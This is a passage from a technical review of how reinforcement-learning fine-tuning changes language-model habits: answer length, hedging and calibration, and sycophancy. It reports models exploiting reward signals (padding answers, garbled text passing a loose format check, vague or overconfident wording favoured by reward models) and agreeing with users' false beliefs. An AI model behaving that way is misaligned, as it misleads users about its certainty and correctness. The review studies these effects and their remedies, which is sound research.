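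Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that a model trained without an explicit KL penalty also tends to stay close to the reference policy, because training starts there and usually stops before convergence. They consider this enough to justify analysing such runs as if they had the penalty.

The reply appears to conflict with Kruszewski and colleagues, who attribute the loss of variety to the same divergence that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* credits with preserving knowledge. This divergence, KL(π ‖ πᵦ), penalizes a policy for giving answers that are improbable under the target, but barely penalizes it for omitting some of the target's answers. A model can therefore keep its abilities on other tasks and still lose most of its ways of answering the prompts it trains on. If it trains on arithmetic, for example, testing its knowledge of chemistry won't show whether it still hedges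 as often in its arithmetic answers.

A small KL divergence from the reference policy also does little to guarantee that any single convention is preserved. In the three-answer example, reward-only gradient ascent reaches 90% accuracy at a divergence of 0.61, close to the minimum of 0.55 for that accuracy. Yet the ratio of hedged to flat right answers rises from 3 to 8. Even at a divergence of 0.1, a convention that starts in 40% of answers can fall to 19% or rise to 62% if all of the divergence comes from changing how often that convention appears.

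## Why answers get longer

Length is the easiest convention to track during training, because measuring it only requires counting tokens. It is also a good test of the theory, because researchers can distinguish growth that is rewarded directly, growth that comes from length's correlation with quality, and growth that the training algorithm causes on its own.

### How much of the reward gain was length

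Early researchers on human feedback noticed that answers got longer and mostly dismissed this as a quirk of the algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain the added length explained. They took fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, a small open model, and trained them on three sets of preferences using PPO, which was then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model was instructed to write both the better and the worse replies.

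They sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. A higher reward within a bin can't come from length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Correlation of reward and length within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
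| Share left under the normal approximation | 48% | 70% | 55% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. Stack did better partly because its answers started close to the length limit, so they had little room to grow.

The last row is a rough calculation from the theory. If reward and length are normally distributed with correlation ρ, an ideal tilt leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the reward gain at any fixed length. All three runs left less than that, so length seems to have grown more than its correlation with reward explains. Length may have been easier for PPO to change than the other features the reward models scored. But the bins mix different prompts, and on WebGPT the lengths before and after training hardly overlap. Tripling the KL coefficient increased the overlap and raised the WebGPT share to 15%, still far below the calculated 48%.

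Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On Stack the figures were 59% and 58%, and on RLCD 64% and 63%. The judges may also favor length, so these results are better evidence about the reward models than about the quality of the answers.

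Picking the longest of eight answers did worse than training for length with PPO. On WebGPT, the longest answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. By the preservation theorem, selecting on length alone should not change the quality of answers of any given length. Unless the spread of lengths explains the difference, PPO changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetitive padding. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, but it barely changed on Stack.

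The preference data favor longer answers only slightly. The longer answer won 55.7% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. WebGPT's data favored longer answers least, but its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual comparisons during reward-model training and found that the models learned little from most of them. The longer answer had won most of the comparisons the models predicted confidently and lost most of those they confidently got wrong.

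On Stack, it helped to balance the data by removing comparisons until long and short answers won equally often. The policy trained on the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted preferences correctly only 52.6% of the time, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length was still 0.62 after balancing.

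### From a weak correlation to a direct payment

Longer answers may also contain more information, so a correlation between score and length doesn't show that a reward model rewards length itself. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this by editing answers. They studied five features: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, they applied the *RATE* method described earlier to 100 questions. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to weaken it again.

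Three people judged each pair of rewrites, and the majority decided. Judging vagueness required knowledge of language research, so three of the paper's authors did it. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of four open reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preferences, and three commercial models used as judges.

| Feature strengthened | People chose it | Reward models chose it |
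|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Structure | about as often as reward models | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | much less often than reward models | about 61% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | somewhat less often than people |

Reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the features. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness and lowest for structure, at around 15%. The commercial judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, and they chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

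Across the rewritten pairs, the features had a mean correlation of −0.12 with human choices but +0.36 with reward-model choices.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one of two answers had a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. Jargon may come with expertise in ordinary data, so people may have chosen those answers for the expertise. Once the rewriting separated the two, people usually rejected the answer with jargon. The reward models were close to indifferent, having learned from comparisons where jargon and expertise were mixed.

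The explanation works less well for length. On the rewritten pairs, people usually rejected the longer version, and human choices correlated with length about the same way in the training data. A simple imbalance in the labels therefore can't easily explain why reward models chose the longer version 60% of the time. Singhal and colleagues found that a few easily learned comparisons can dominate training, which might explain it, but nobody has tested that on these models.

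Whatever the cause, a reward model can turn a weak or indirect correlation in its data into a direct reward for length. Length is then no longer a reward-ignored feature, so the preservation theorem no longer applies to the mix of long and short answers that are otherwise equally good. How far the mix moves depends on the size of the length reward relative to β. The percentages in the table don't give that size, because they count how often the altered answer scored higher, not by how much.

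To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues started with comparisons in which neither answer showed a given feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, then trained the models to prefer the original winner, using 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

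| Feature | Change in choosing the altered answer (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The reward models clearly improved only on vagueness and jargon. They chose the longer version less often overall, but their choices on individual pairs agreed with people's hardly more often than before. They had not chosen structured or sycophantic versions more often than people did to begin with, so lowering those rates probably overcorrected.

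Later work has found the same problem with overcorrection. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used a model to pad correct math answers to an average of 477 words. An older reward model scored the padded answers higher, while some of the best recent ones scored them lower. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias shifts training pressure to other biases the reward model relies on. It cites a 2025 study in which two methods for removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

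Replacing the reward model with a written list of criteria doesn't remove the reward for length either. *Reward Bias Substitution* also describes an experiment in which 90.2% of the weight went to criteria about what an answer had to include. Answers to the same prompt that met more of these criteria were longer, but meeting the criteria about what to leave out had no such relation to length. Covering more points takes more words, so some of the added length may be what the developer asked for.

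### Growth from the training formula

Answers often grow longer during training even when the reward depends only on the final answer, not on length. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on examples. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO's formula could also be responsible for the model's lengthening answers, which many people had taken as a sign of developing reasoning.

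GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage A, then averages over the answer's L tokens. Since an answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, averaging changes the push on the whole answer from A to A/L. The push therefore depends on length, even though the checker's grade does not. Short right answers, which have a positive advantage, get a larger push upward than long ones, while long wrong answers get a smaller push downward than short ones.

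Suppose a model gives four answers equally often: a right one and a wrong one of 100 tokens, and a right one and a wrong one of 400 tokens. An update that follows A/L might add 0.4 to the log probability of the short right answer and 0.1 to that of the long one, and subtract the same amounts for the wrong answers of those lengths. After renormalizing, the average length falls from 250 tokens to 228 for right answers and rises from 250 to 272 for wrong ones. The overall average falls only from 250 to 245. Without the division by L, the update would not depend on length within either group, so each group's average would stay at 250, as the preservation theorem implies.

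Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with their corrected version, Dr. GRPO. In both runs, answers got longer while reward was rising. Once reward rose more slowly, they kept getting longer with GRPO but largely stopped with Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the test questions were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by answer length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length averaging. The five open-source versions of PPO that they inspected also divided by length, although PPO's published formula doesn't.

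Two other results suggest that wrong answers are the source of the growth. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that repeated fine-tuning on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than fine-tuning on right answers alone. In *R²PO* (2026), correct answers to school arithmetic questions stayed at 212 tokens under GRPO, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. The second result is weak evidence because it comes from only 100 questions. Also, as a model improves, a larger share of its remaining mistakes are on harder questions, which tend to need longer answers anyway.

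The same averaging can shorten answers if correct ones dominate the updates. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained a text-and-image model with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant that limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. With everything else fixed, GRPO lengthened the answers and GSPO shortened them. The researchers explain that GSPO, as usually run, discards more of the signal from wrong answers, so the remaining updates mainly favor short correct ones. Multiplying each answer's loss by its length removed the bias. On two text models, average length then rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens and from 6,757 to 11,014. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, rose from 11.8% to 14.7% and from 76.7% to 83.6%.

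Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, report results that seem at first to contradict those of Liu, Chen and colleagues. In their tests on a model with 104 billion parameters, averaging over each answer's tokens kept length flat, while summing over them made answers longer. They conclude that summing favors long answers because it gives them larger gradients. But summing adds no preference for length of its own, because it follows exactly from treating each answer as a single choice, and a longer answer's log probability has more terms. The growth could therefore come from the reward, whose effect averaging had masked, or from the way updates to one answer affect others.

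Tang and colleagues also found a case in which answers got longer without increasing reward. With a loose format check, the model wrote its answer and then continued with garbled text. When they changed the check to give credit only to answers that ended properly, the garbled text disappeared.

### Whether longer reasoning is more often right

By the covariance rule, reward lengthens answers to a prompt if the longer answers to that prompt are more often right. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training runs with longer answers scored higher, with a correlation of 0.87 over ten runs of one model and 0.97 over six runs of another. Comparisons between runs can't establish that longer answers to the same prompt are more often right. The paper leaves open whether length raised accuracy, better training raised both, or something else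 explains the correlation.

Among answers to the same prompt, though, longer ones can be less likely to be correct. *Re²* (2026) drew 128 answers to each problem and found this pattern at every level of difficulty. It suggests that a bad start leads to a long attempt that seldom recovers. On such prompts, the ideal posterior would shorten the answers.

The sign of the within-prompt covariance between length and reward may well change during training. A base model's answers include quick guesses as well as worked solutions, and the worked solutions are probably longer and more often right. Once guesses are rare, the longest answers may mostly be those in which the reasoning went wrong. This would explain why length and reward rise together early in training, but it is a conjecture. Testing it would require measuring the covariance repeatedly over a single run.

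Answer length also depends on the training questions. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained with GSPO on a mixed set of science questions, answers got shorter. When they added harder mathematics problems and kept the same algorithm, answers got longer. Answers also got shorter in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which trained two models on programming tasks. The paper suggests that shorter answers were more likely to finish within the token limit, but did not measure how many answers exceeded it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), GRPO with a reward for the final answer reduced answers to almost nothing. With the paper's own reward, which also scores the reasoning, answer length grew sharply unless the reward included a length penalty.

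Some of the growth in answers to a prompt doesn't come from the rewards on that prompt. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked questions that a model already answered correctly in every sample at the start of training. All the answers to such a question earn the same reward, so GRPO's advantage is zero and the ideal posterior equals the reference policy. The answers still got longer, on both training and test questions. The same kind of spillover through shared parameters made models copy wrong hints in the experiment by Soubki and colleagues.

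Tang and colleagues saw the same growth on easy questions with the 104-billion-parameter model. They counted a question as easy if the model currently got it right on the first attempt, so harder questions may have joined the group over time and added to the increase. In another test, which avoids that problem, doubling the maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but raised reward only marginally.

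### What length penalties cost

In the normal example, holding length fixed reduced the gain in quality by a quarter. The penalties that Singhal and colleagues tried in reward-model training also hurt results. Subtracting a length term from the reward made training fail on two of their three datasets. On RLCD, it cut answers from 94 to 72 tokens, and the shorter answers won 44% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO.

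On tasks whose answers can be checked, a moderate length penalty can raise accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models on mathematics, and one of them also on programming, with penalties of many strengths. In most settings, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. For Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME, the best penalized run reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the run without a penalty reached 19.5% with more than 12,000.

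These runs had no KL penalty, so without a length penalty the objective was essentially accuracy alone. No policy can be more accurate on the training questions than one that maximizes this objective, so either the unpenalized run stopped short of the optimum, or shorter reasoning generalized better to new questions.

Stronger penalties lowered accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, two of the models kept improving with length across the whole range, one from 27.4% to 35.6%. Nohara and colleagues also found that the accuracy of a model's most common answer to a question kept rising at lengths where its average accuracy had stopped improving. Long reasoning moved the center of the distribution toward the right answer but made individual answers vary more. A user who samples many answers and takes the most common one may therefore want a weaker penalty than a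 user who samples one.

When a length penalty applies can matter as much as its strength. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a model to judge code over several rounds of interaction. With a constant penalty, the median response fell from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens and the success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. The paper's alternative penalizes a long answer only if its reward was at least 0.9 and at least a quarter of the attempts at that task shared the top reward. This spares rare successes on hard tasks. The alternative also shortened responses, and it avoided a late decline in reward that occurred without length control.

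Tang and colleagues changed the reference policy instead. They took the shortest correct answer from several attempts at each question, had the model remove redundant steps, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. This raised their largest, trillion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2026 AIME from 84.2% to 88.1%, and they resumed reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model. Later they trained the model to work within whichever of three token limits the user selects in the prompt.

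| Setting | Average tokens | 2026 AIME | IMOAnswerBench (olympiad problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 54.1% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 70.8% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 72.7% |

Going from the low to the medium setting uses about 5,700 more tokens and adds 22 points on the AIME. Going from medium to high uses another 12,700 tokens and adds 0.6 points.

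## Which expressions of doubt fade and which spread

"Hedging" covers several habits. Asked how long a sprained ankle takes to heal, an assistant might express uncertainty about a fact ("probably about six weeks"), abstain ("I don't know"), add a protective disclaimer ("I'm an AI, not a doctor") or make a claim so vague that it can hardly be wrong ("recovery times vary"). Each is related to reward differently, so the covariance rule predicts a different change for each.

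| | Correctness check | Human raters | Safety-minded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | Falls if wrong answers contain it more often | Falls if raters like a confident tone | Rises if hedged errors cost less than confident ones |
| Abstention | Falls | Falls, unless raters can spot wrong guesses | Rises |
| Disclaimer | Changes little | Depends on the raters' instructions | Rises, perhaps on every question |
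| Vagueness | Falls | Rises if raters miss the lack of content | Rises |

A correctness check doesn't score "probably" or "I'm not a doctor", but "probably" can still become rarer, as hedging did in the arithmetic example. Disclaimers should change little because they tend to depend more on the topic than on whether an answer is right. Abstentions and vague answers fail any check that requires a specific answer.

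Human raters often can't verify an answer, so its tone may influence them. A reward that subtracts points for false or harmful statements, or adds points for caution, favors all four habits. Vague answers can easily score well under such a reward, because a claim with little content is seldom false.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because most tests mark answers only right or wrong. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this marking, a test-taker who is 10% sure of an answer expects 0.1 points from guessing and 0 from abstaining.

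They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. Guessing then beats abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is above t. The table gives the expected score of a guess, while abstaining always scores 0. (The paper lists the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | Right/wrong marking | t = 0.5, mistakes cost 1 | t = 0.75, mistakes cost 3 |
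|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

This argument is about the best strategy on a test. The result is less worrying if a developer uses right/wrong marking as a training reward. Abstentions and wrong answers earn the same reward, so by the preservation theorem, the ideal posterior keeps their ratio fixed, and both become rarer as right answers become more common.

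Training can teach a model to pick out the right answer on the training questions, but often not on new ones. Suppose that only the tendency to guess carries over to a new question, and that the model's guesses there are right one time in six. The average reward of a guess is then 1/6, so the best policy that changes only how often the model guesses multiplies the odds of guessing by exp(1/(6β)). If β is set so that a right answer has a multiplier of 9, this factor is about 1.44.

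| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Ideal posterior | 50% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| Only the willingness to guess changes | 11.4% | 57.0% | 31.6% |
| The same, with mistakes costing 1 point | 4.3% | 21.5% | 74.3% |

In the third row, the model's accuracy rises by 1.4 points and its error rate by 7 points. In the last row, with a penalty for mistakes, the model makes fewer errors but also loses more than half of its right answers.

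### How raters and reward models score doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain", in models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When prompted to express their certainty, base models in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families used weakeners more often than strengtheners, while models trained with human feedback used strengtheners more often. A GPT-3 version with only supervised fine-tuning still used weakeners more often, which suggests that the feedback stage caused the reversal.

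In four sets of preference data used to train an open reward model, weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the texts that lost a comparison and 4.47% of those that won. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in the losing texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters therefore favored plain statements over those that expressed either doubt or certainty.

Hedged answers may have been worse in other ways, so these counts don't prove that raters disliked doubt itself. But the reward model trained on such data did penalize the wording. On questions about capital cities, plain replies averaged 4.03, replies with strengtheners 0.82 and replies with weakeners −1.86. At β = 1, the 5.9-point gap between plain replies and those with weakeners would divide the odds of a hedged answer, relative to an otherwise equal plain one, by about 360.

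In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took two copies of the same answer and added a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently gave the confident copy the higher score, even when the answer had lost its original comparison. Since the copies differed only in stated confidence, the reward models were scoring that confidence directly.

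By contrast, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favor vague answers that people usually reject. A reward model that also penalizes expressed uncertainty would discourage "probably about six weeks" and encourage "recovery times vary", although only the first gives the reader an estimate.

Dropping hedges also makes a model sound certain to readers, even if it never claims to be. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening of an AI's reply and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on replies with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as those with strengtheners. When the opening contained a weakener, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

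### Confidence before and after training

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. Researchers measure confidence either from the probabilities a model assigns to its answers or from the confidence it states in words or numbers. Training can affect these two measures differently.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gives an early example based on probabilities. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the version after reinforcement learning was not. Kalai and colleagues, who reprint the report's plots, explain that pretraining tends to produce calibration because further pretraining would raise or lower the probabilities of a whole class of answers if that fit the training text better. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, so nothing keeps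 the model calibrated.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports a similar result for three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The base version and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed one version of Llama-3.1-8B through every stage of training after pretraining. At each stage, they asked it 22,267 factual questions and counted the answers with an average token probability of at least 95%.

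| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 96% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 92% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 24.62% | 3.83% | 87% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common, but confident correct answers also nearly quadrupled. The last column is the better measure of lost calibration, and most of its decline came before the final stage. Other parts of the paper call for some caution, since one table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy falling after post-training and another shows it rising.

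The usual measure for stated confidence is expected calibration error. Answers are grouped by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. If a model is overconfident in every group, this equals its overall mean confidence minus its overall accuracy.

Calibration error can fall while a model becomes more confident. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, yet in their results for Llama3-8B the error fell in 9 of 12 tests. On school arithmetic with written reasoning, it fell from 0.437 to 0.257 while accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. Adding error and accuracy gives an average stated confidence of about 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after, so the error fell because accuracy rose closer to a confidence that was already near the maximum.

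Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe a model that became more confident on new kinds of question without becoming much more accurate. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded only correctness. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy rose only from 53.3% to 53.9%, and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Adding accuracy and calibration error gives the average stated confidence, which rose from about 93% to 100% in both cases.

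In theory, the ideal posterior makes hedged answers more reliable than they were before conditioning, but published measurements mostly find models that are too confident. The two are compatible because the theory describes the training questions, where accuracy rises along with confidence, while most measurements use new questions.

Ma, Wen and colleagues also found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) that confidence rose on new questions. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a correctness check, then tested it on the 2024 AIME, where average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of calibration error that counts only overconfident groups of answers rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

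Their explanation is partly wrong because it assumes that any policy with the highest possible accuracy must put all its probability on one answer, when any mix of right answers is just as accurate. It also assumes that confidence is higher in right answers than in wrong ones, and that assumption is enough for the covariance rule to predict rising confidence.

### Rarer, uninformative or everywhere

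Comparing how often a model hedges in its right and wrong answers shows more about what happened to its hedges than calibration error alone does. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. The invented figures below illustrate three ways a useful hedge can fail.

| | Right answers with a hedge | Wrong answers with a hedge | Ratio |
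|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| The hedge becomes rarer | 5% | 15% | 3 |
| The hedge stops marking doubtful answers | 35% | 35% | 1 |
| The hedge becomes boilerplate | 97% | 99% | 1.02 |

A hedge that becomes rarer is still as reliable a warning when it appears, but 85% of wrong answers now come without one. Similarly, the chat models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 rarely expressed any degree of certainty unless the prompt asked for it. When it did, answers with weakeners were right 32% of the time and answers with strengtheners 53%, so the wording still helped predict whether an answer was right.

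When Damani and colleagues rewarded a model only for correctness, its stated confidence stopped helping to tell right answers from wrong ones. They measured how often a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so chance gives 0.50. The base model scored only 0.54, and the trained model scored 0.50.

Sampling a model repeatedly doesn't necessarily recover the missing signal. Huang, Li and colleagues tested whether disagreement in meaning among a model's repeated answers could separate right answers from wrong ones. On the same kind of scale, this disagreement measure scored 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones.

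Lowering confidence on every answer can hide this problem. During training, one method proposed by Leng and colleagues raises the reward for a confident answer that scores above the recent average and lowers it for one that scores below. On a test of common sense, this brought Llama3-8B's stated confidence closer to its overall accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.046 compared with 0.173 under ordinary PPO. But its stated confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.58 with either method.

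Disclaimers are a clear example of boilerplate, and they can disappear quickly. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted only explicit statements that the model isn't a medical professional, so advice to see a doctor didn't qualify. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 99% of its answers about test results, so a patient couldn't use the disclaimers to work out which interpretations to doubt.

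The disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included no disclaimers in its answers about test results. In a parallel test with medical images, more accurate models used fewer disclaimers (correlation −0.64).

A correctness reward could produce such a correlation only if answers with disclaimers were wrong more often than other answers to the same question. A comparison between models can't show that. A fall from 99% to nothing looks more like a deliberate change than a side effect, since answers without a disclaimer went from 1% to 100%. But these are separate models from different companies, not one model before and after training, and Sharma and colleagues point out that the companies don't publish what they changed.

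### Paying for accurate confidence

The most direct remedy is to make doubt part of the reward. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer, and score it with the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with the outcome c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

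r = c − (q − c)²

A right answer earns 1 with full confidence and 0.75 with 50% confidence. A wrong answer earns −1 with full confidence, −0.25 with 50%, and 0 with none. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward works out to

average of r = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest at q = p, so the best policy is to state the true probability. The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the best answer is still the one most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 100% earns −0.40. Without the correctness term, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

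The ideal posterior, however, wouldn't learn to express doubt from this reward. Any given answer to a training question is either right or wrong, so the right answer with 100% confidence earns the highest reward. Intermediate confidence increases reward only because the network can't predict which of its answers will pass and has to treat similar cases alike. This remedy therefore depends on shared parameters, which also spread the copying of wrong hints in the experiment by Soubki and colleagues. A model that memorized its training questions would gain no reward by stating doubt about them.

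Damani and colleagues trained with GRPO and no KL penalty on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to find the answer.

| | Base model | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA separation of right from wrong | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
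| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on those datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Separation on those datasets | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Unlike Leng and colleagues' method, RLCR improved separation as well as calibration. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyze its own uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without writing such an analysis.

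An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. The model could also state high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that the stated numbers still cluster on a few values shared by right and wrong answers. The paper therefore takes confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of written numbers.

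Researchers also disagree about how much accuracy is lost. Damani and colleagues found a drop of about one point on HotpotQA, but Ma and colleagues found a noticeable drop on the AIME. Ma's group rewards the answer and the confidence separately, applying each reward only to its own tokens. Across five mathematics tests, this method matched ordinary GRPO's accuracy, beat RLCR's by 4.3%, and reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128.

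All these methods need a checkable answer and produce a number. They don't directly train a model to write "probably" in the right places, abstain, or stop adding disclaimers to everything. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists a 2024 approach that may suit ordinary prose better, in which a surrogate reader of the text provides the reward.

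## How flattery grows

People who rate answers they can't check may reward agreement as well as confidence. *Sycophancy* here means agreeing with a user's false belief, and *flattery* means praising something beyond its merit. Neither term covers courtesies such as thanking people, acknowledging how they feel and correcting them gently, which are human conventions that a developer may want to keep.

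Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. Answering yes would be sycophantic. Calling the question exceptionally perceptive would be flattery, even if the right answer followed. Mentioning that many people believe this, then correcting the belief, would only be courteous.

Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy as the model's probability of endorsing a false belief, averaged over prompts that convey one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider category, inappropriate agreement, which also covers agreement with preferences and self-assessments that should be challenged.

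To test for flattery, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five assistants for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, with and without a remark that the user liked the text or had written it. The remark often made the feedback more positive, even though a poem is no better because the user wrote it.

### Agreement before any reward

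Pretrained models already defer to users to some extent, so the question is what reward adds. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 saved versions of open models from five families, from pretraining to release. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". For questions a model got right without the suggestion, they measured its lead (the log-odds of the right answer against the suggested wrong one) and the push (how much the suggestion reduces that lead). The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

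Suggestions shifted every pretrained model's answers, and a professor's opinion shifted them more than the opinion of a stranger who is usually wrong. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse any answer, yet it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's opinion, so much of the shift wasn't deference.

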